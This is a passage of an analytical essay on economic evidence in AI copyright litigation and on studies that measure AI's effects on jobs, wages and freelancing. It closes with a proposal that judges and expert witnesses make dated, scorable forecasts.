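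OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to strike a supplemental report by another of the plaintiffs' experts, Michael Lasinski, and to bar the plaintiffs from citing or relying on the Amazon study. They contended that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn declarations. On 2 October 2026 the plaintiffs told the court they would no longer rely on the study, and four days later Stein granted the motion "without opposition" in a one-paragraph order, as PayAuthors reports in *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

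The authors stopped defending the paper, so Stein had no dispute to resolve and did not judge the study. He did not say that its method was unreliable, that its data were wrong or that market dilution is legally irrelevant. He also did not decide who had paid for the study or exclude it under Rule 702. A developer that cites the order as proof that a court rejected the findings would be misdescribing it.

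The funding dispute would have mattered if the authors had fought the motion. A judge may give academic research more weight than a report commissioned by a party, because the researchers are supposed to have no stake in the answer. If lawyers had paid for the study, opponents would have wanted to know who chose the genres, the dates and the cut-off for calling a book AI-written. But funding would not change the arithmetic, and the study's main weaknesses, such as a sample that starts with no older books, are visible in the paper whoever paid for it.

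Access to the publisher's confidential sales data would have been a problem in any case, because defendants would have had good reason to insist on seeing the figures before a court relied on the results. Withdrawing the paper avoided that dispute.

The order covers only the two groups of class cases brought by authors, and it leaves in place their other evidence of market harm, including figures on how many new books contain AI text. Those figures are better evidence of the number of competing books than of lost sales. Without the study, the authors' dilution argument relies more on inference and looks more like the one that failed in *Kadrey*. They are better placed than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs in one respect, because they argued dilution directly and OpenAI has had to answer it. Plaintiffs in other courts can still offer the study, but they are likely to face the same questions about its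 funding.

### Fifty-six outside briefs

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs. Kang reports that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. On 30 October OpenAI had published excerpts from 20 filings that back fair use, including the federal government's, but left out the briefs on the other side.

Economists took part on both sides. Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel prize in economics, joined a brief for the plaintiffs. Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management, filed one of the 20 briefs that OpenAI excerpted. His 2024 paper on copyright and generative AI, which modelled training as a bargaining problem, reached mixed conclusions. He found that copyright protection leaves society better off than no protection when a developer can negotiate with each owner. When a model needs too many works for that, whether protection is better depends on how much the owners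 are harmed and how much their works improve the model. He also found that a rule resembling fair use, applied after the training, could do better than either full protection or none.

The experts in New York disagree about those two quantities, and an amicus brief can't supply them. Its author is not deposed, and a judge who needs to know whether traffic or sales fell has to rely on the parties' evidence.

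## Using these methods to measure AI's wider economic effects

Economists who study AI's effect on jobs and wages use much the same tools as the experts in the copyright cases. They don't have to work out how much of the effect depends on copyrighted training data, which makes their task easier. But workers who lose one kind of job often find another, so a loss in one market can lead to a gain elsewhere, which makes the overall effect harder to measure.

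### A release date for AI agents

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses an event study to test whether companies more exposed to AI agents advertised fewer jobs after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its programming agent Claude Code. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and uses other software along the way.

The economists measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how strongly its share price tended to move in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. The weekly usage figures came from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. The economists fixed the exposure scores just before the release and then tracked job postings at 1,784 listed companies. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five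 in six companies, postings grew 4.73 percent less over the next six months. The difference came from non-senior jobs.

This design is stronger than that of Meta's sales study in *Kadrey*, which covered eight weeks. It allows six months for an effect to appear, and the economists checked that exposure did not predict postings before the release. But the gap appeared as early as October 2025, when agents' share of the text that OpenRouter processed had risen only from 8.5 to 10.3 percent. That share did not pass 40 percent until February. Some employers may have cut hiring in anticipation of agents, or something else may explain part of the early gap.

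The result is also only relative. If agents had reduced hiring by the same amount at every company, the study would have found nothing.

### More and less exposed workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known comparison of exposed and unexposed groups. It uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

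Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. When they compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, they found a gap of 18 percentage points, which halved after they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had college degrees. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that exposed occupations cluster in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance, and that job postings for those occupations started falling when rates rose in 2022. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for exposure to interest rates, so rates alone probably don't explain it.

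*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. The results ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young workers' employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations too, but it fell no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. That is fairly good evidence that something other than adoption caused the fall, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024.

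Other findings of "no effect" are less informative. The Budget Lab at Yale and the think tank Brookings reported that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI held steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab again found no clear signal in its October 2026 update, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

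*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how much job loss such findings could have missed. American workers report that AI saves them about 2 percent of their working hours, or roughly 0.36 of an hour for each hour they spend using it. Even if employers cut jobs to match every hour saved, the loss could go undetected, because Meng and Chen's re-estimate of the Budget Lab's comparison is compatible with a loss of up to 0.39 of an hour per hour of AI use. The calculation rests on several strong assumptions, but it shows how large an effect the data could have missed. Meta's study and the public version of OpenAI's traffic study lack such an estimate.

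### Demand for workers and for what they make

A model of demand can separate two effects of AI on hiring that a simple comparison mixes together. If AI makes a company more productive, the company may grow and hire more people of every kind. AI may also take over tasks that one kind of worker used to do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated both effects in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They compared foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of companies that had not.

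At the adopters' branches, junior employees became a smaller share of the workforce, mainly because senior employment grew. In a hypothetical company with 50 junior and 50 senior employees, AI raises the need for staff by 10 percent, which would add five people to each group. But AI also takes over five juniors' worth of tasks, so the company ends up with 50 juniors and 55 seniors. The junior share falls from 50 percent to just under 48 percent, although nobody has lost a job.

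The split depends on the model's assumptions, as the estimate of readers' gains from AI books did. The economists also inferred adoption from job advertisements that mention generative AI, so they would miss a company that uses it but doesn't mention it in its advertisements.

An experiment can measure customers' demand directly. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others on its own. Players would pay an average of $0.47 to play an AI-designed game instead of a basic version, and $0.37 for a human-designed one. Games by creative professionals also did worse than the AI's games. Telling players whether a person or an AI had designed a game did not measurably change the gap, which is some evidence that labelling AI books on Amazon would not protect human authors much.

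A court could commission the same experiment with short stories. It would show which stories readers value more, but it would not give a diversion ratio, because players in the original experiment priced one game at a time and never chose between a human-made game and an AI-made one.

### Logs of what people ask AI to do

In the OpenAI cases, the chat logs showed how often ChatGPT repeated articles. Anthropic has used its own logs to estimate how much of each job people are handing over to Claude. Its researchers started from a government-sponsored list of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. They counted a task as covered if it often appeared in work-related conversations, and gave it half weight if Claude only assisted. Computer programmers had the highest share of tasks covered, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no tasks covered.

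The researchers then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimated that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point, so they would have noticed if unemployment in the exposed group had doubled from 3 to 6 percent. They also found that the rate at which young people started exposed jobs fell by 14 percent, though this result was only just statistically significant.

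Usage logs are a better guide to current exposure than estimates of what AI could do in theory. In Anthropic's data, Claude covers 33 percent of computing and mathematical tasks, while AI could in theory cover 94 percent. But the data come only from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic decides how to sort the conversations. Outside economists who use Anthropic's index work from totals, whereas the publishers suing OpenAI could search its logs themselves.

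### Payments to freelancers and to AI companies

Licences between publishers and developers gave courts some evidence of what training data is worth. The nearest equivalent for jobs is a record of what companies spend on workers and on AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses such records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. It compares companies by how heavily they relied on freelance platforms such as Upwork in early 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had added about $0.03 of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic for every $1 they had cut from freelance platforms, and the next group had added $0.30.

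Stevens reads the 3 cents as a saving of 20 to 25 times, but that overstates what companies saved. The 3 cents doesn't include the time of employees who now do the work with a chatbot, or spending on AI from Google or Microsoft.

A company that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in one period will probably spend less later even without AI, because one large project may have accounted for the spending. Some of the $1 in the comparison would therefore have disappeared anyway, a problem he does not discuss. The records also don't include the price of any single job, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining freelancers now charge less.

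Wages, the price of labor, have not obviously fallen. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Borri and his co-authors found no decline in advertised pay. Average pay can rise just because companies hire fewer beginners, so neither result shows that a typical worker is better off.

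### What a lawsuit adds and takes away

Litigation can compel evidence that an academic economist would struggle to get, such as a random sample of ChatGPT conversations or testimony from a developer's staff. Academics depend on permission, which can come with restrictions. OpenRouter licensed its data to Borri's team on condition that they not share the original records, and a large publisher set similar terms for the Amazon study of AI novels.

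In a lawsuit, someone also has to specify the counterfactual, as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey*. Studies of jobs are often vaguer about whether they compare the present with no AI, with less use of AI, or with AI as it was a few months earlier.

The other side then pays an expert to find mistakes. Academics also check each other's work, but more slowly, as in the dispute over interest rates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have since updated their paper with new data and replaced their headline measure with a simpler one, whereas an expert report in a lawsuit usually doesn't change after the court's deadline.

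However, the public may never see much of the evidence, such as the redacted traffic findings in the OpenAI cases. The parties also choose what to study, and the publishers in *Hachette* chose not to measure lost sales.

Evidence can drop out of a case for reasons unrelated to its quality, as the Amazon study did in New York. A ruling also covers only the parties, and the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* are a poor sample of writers and an even poorer sample of workers in general.

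### What both kinds of research miss

**Comparison groups are affected too.** If 100 people work in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed ones, and AI moves five of them from exposed to unexposed jobs, employment becomes 95 and 105, a gap of about 10 percent, although nobody is out of work. Comparisons can also understate AI's effect. About 40 percent of the Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, so the comparison between workplaces was partly between heavier and lighter use.

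**AI changes faster than researchers can publish.** Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records stop in December 2024, but their paper appeared in March 2026. By then, agents' share of the text that OpenRouter processed had risen from 0.3 percent in January 2025 to over half, and it reached 77 percent by September 2026. Their result is good evidence about chatbots but almost none about agents.

Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, checked the acknowledgments in 11,718 economics papers and found that the share thanking a research assistant fell only from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after. He warned that papers appear well after the research is done, so the newest tools may not show up yet. Payroll data shorten this delay. Brynjolfsson's paper, which used them, came out two months after its last figures.

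Sellers' losses do not measure what buyers gain. If a family replaces a $60 tutor with a free chatbot, the tutor loses $60 and measured spending falls, but the child may learn just as much. A judge in a copyright case can mostly ignore such gains, but an estimate of AI's effect on output has to include them. Figures on jobs or revenue leave them out, so they will make the economy look worse off than it is.

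**Some work never comes into existence.** Young workers' employment fell because employers hired less, so most of those affected were people who were never hired, much like novelists whom readers never discover. Studies can also miss new kinds of work because, as a Brookings review of the research notes, they naturally focus on occupations that exist today. Borri's team tracked a fixed set of employers, and the main payroll sample includes only firms present throughout, so both mostly exclude jobs at start-ups. Surveys do capture some new work. In Denmark, 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools reported entirely new tasks.

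### Judges and forecasters

A judge who thinks harm is 70 percent likely may rule either way, depending on who has the burden of proof and what each side filed. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought future harm quite possible and still ruled for Meta, so it would be a mistake to count the ruling as a forecast that AI won't harm authors' markets.

Judges also get little feedback on their forecasts. An appeals court reviews the legal reasoning and the evidence in the record, which stops at the time of the ruling. Nobody is responsible for checking five years later whether sales fell. Some of Chhabria's forecasts about types of books have been partly checked, but only because two research teams happened to study Amazon.

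Public forecasts about AI and jobs can also be hard to check. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Even if the job losses haven't happened by then, the forecast won't be strictly wrong, because he said only that they could happen. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. His forecast has a number and a date, but checking it requires an estimate of what productivity growth would have been without AI.

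Older predictions have a poor record. Anthropic's report cites a well-known study that found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

Expertise and a financial stake don't guarantee accuracy either. Conlon and Schwardmann paid their game designers for accurate predictions of what players would pay. Amateurs expected the AI's games to fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less, but players would pay more for the AI's games. Both groups corrected their predictions after reading the AI's design idea, before seeing any sales figures. Judges might likewise learn more from reading a few AI-written novels than from an author's or a developer's opinion of them.

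### A prediction that someone can score

Chhabria's forecast that AI could substantially reduce sales of typical romance and spy novels has no date, amount or probability, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. A judge could instead write:

If courts still allow training on copyrighted novels at the end of 2028, there is a 70 percent chance that self-published thrillers without AI text released that year will earn at least 20 percent less per title, after inflation, in their first 90 days than those released in 2025.

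The judge would also have to name the sales data, the AI detector and the person who will do the calculation by a set date in 2029. The prediction would be void if Congress or a higher court banned such training before then. If the ruling might change the outcome, the judge could write one prediction for each possible ruling and score only the one for the ruling actually made.

A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

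| Stated probability | Score if earnings fall by 20 percent or more | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One score says little about a judge's accuracy, since a well-calibrated judge who says 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten. The method becomes useful after perhaps a few dozen predictions. A judge could also estimate a 10 percent chance that earnings will fall by more than 60 percent, which would record the small risk of a very large loss that a more-likely-than-not finding leaves out.

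The thriller prediction would not settle how much of any fall the copying caused. That needs a separate, testable prediction. For instance, a judge might give a 60 percent chance that at least 55 percent of 1,000 thriller readers will prefer stories from a model trained on copyrighted novels to stories from an otherwise identical model trained without them. A court-appointed expert could run that test within a year.

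Judges may be reluctant to publish such numbers because the losing side would quote them on appeal. Requiring them from expert witnesses would be easier. Each economist would attach a few dated predictions to their report, and the court would keep a public list of how accurate the predictions were. Some economists testify in many cases, so a later judge could check the accuracy of their earlier forecasts.
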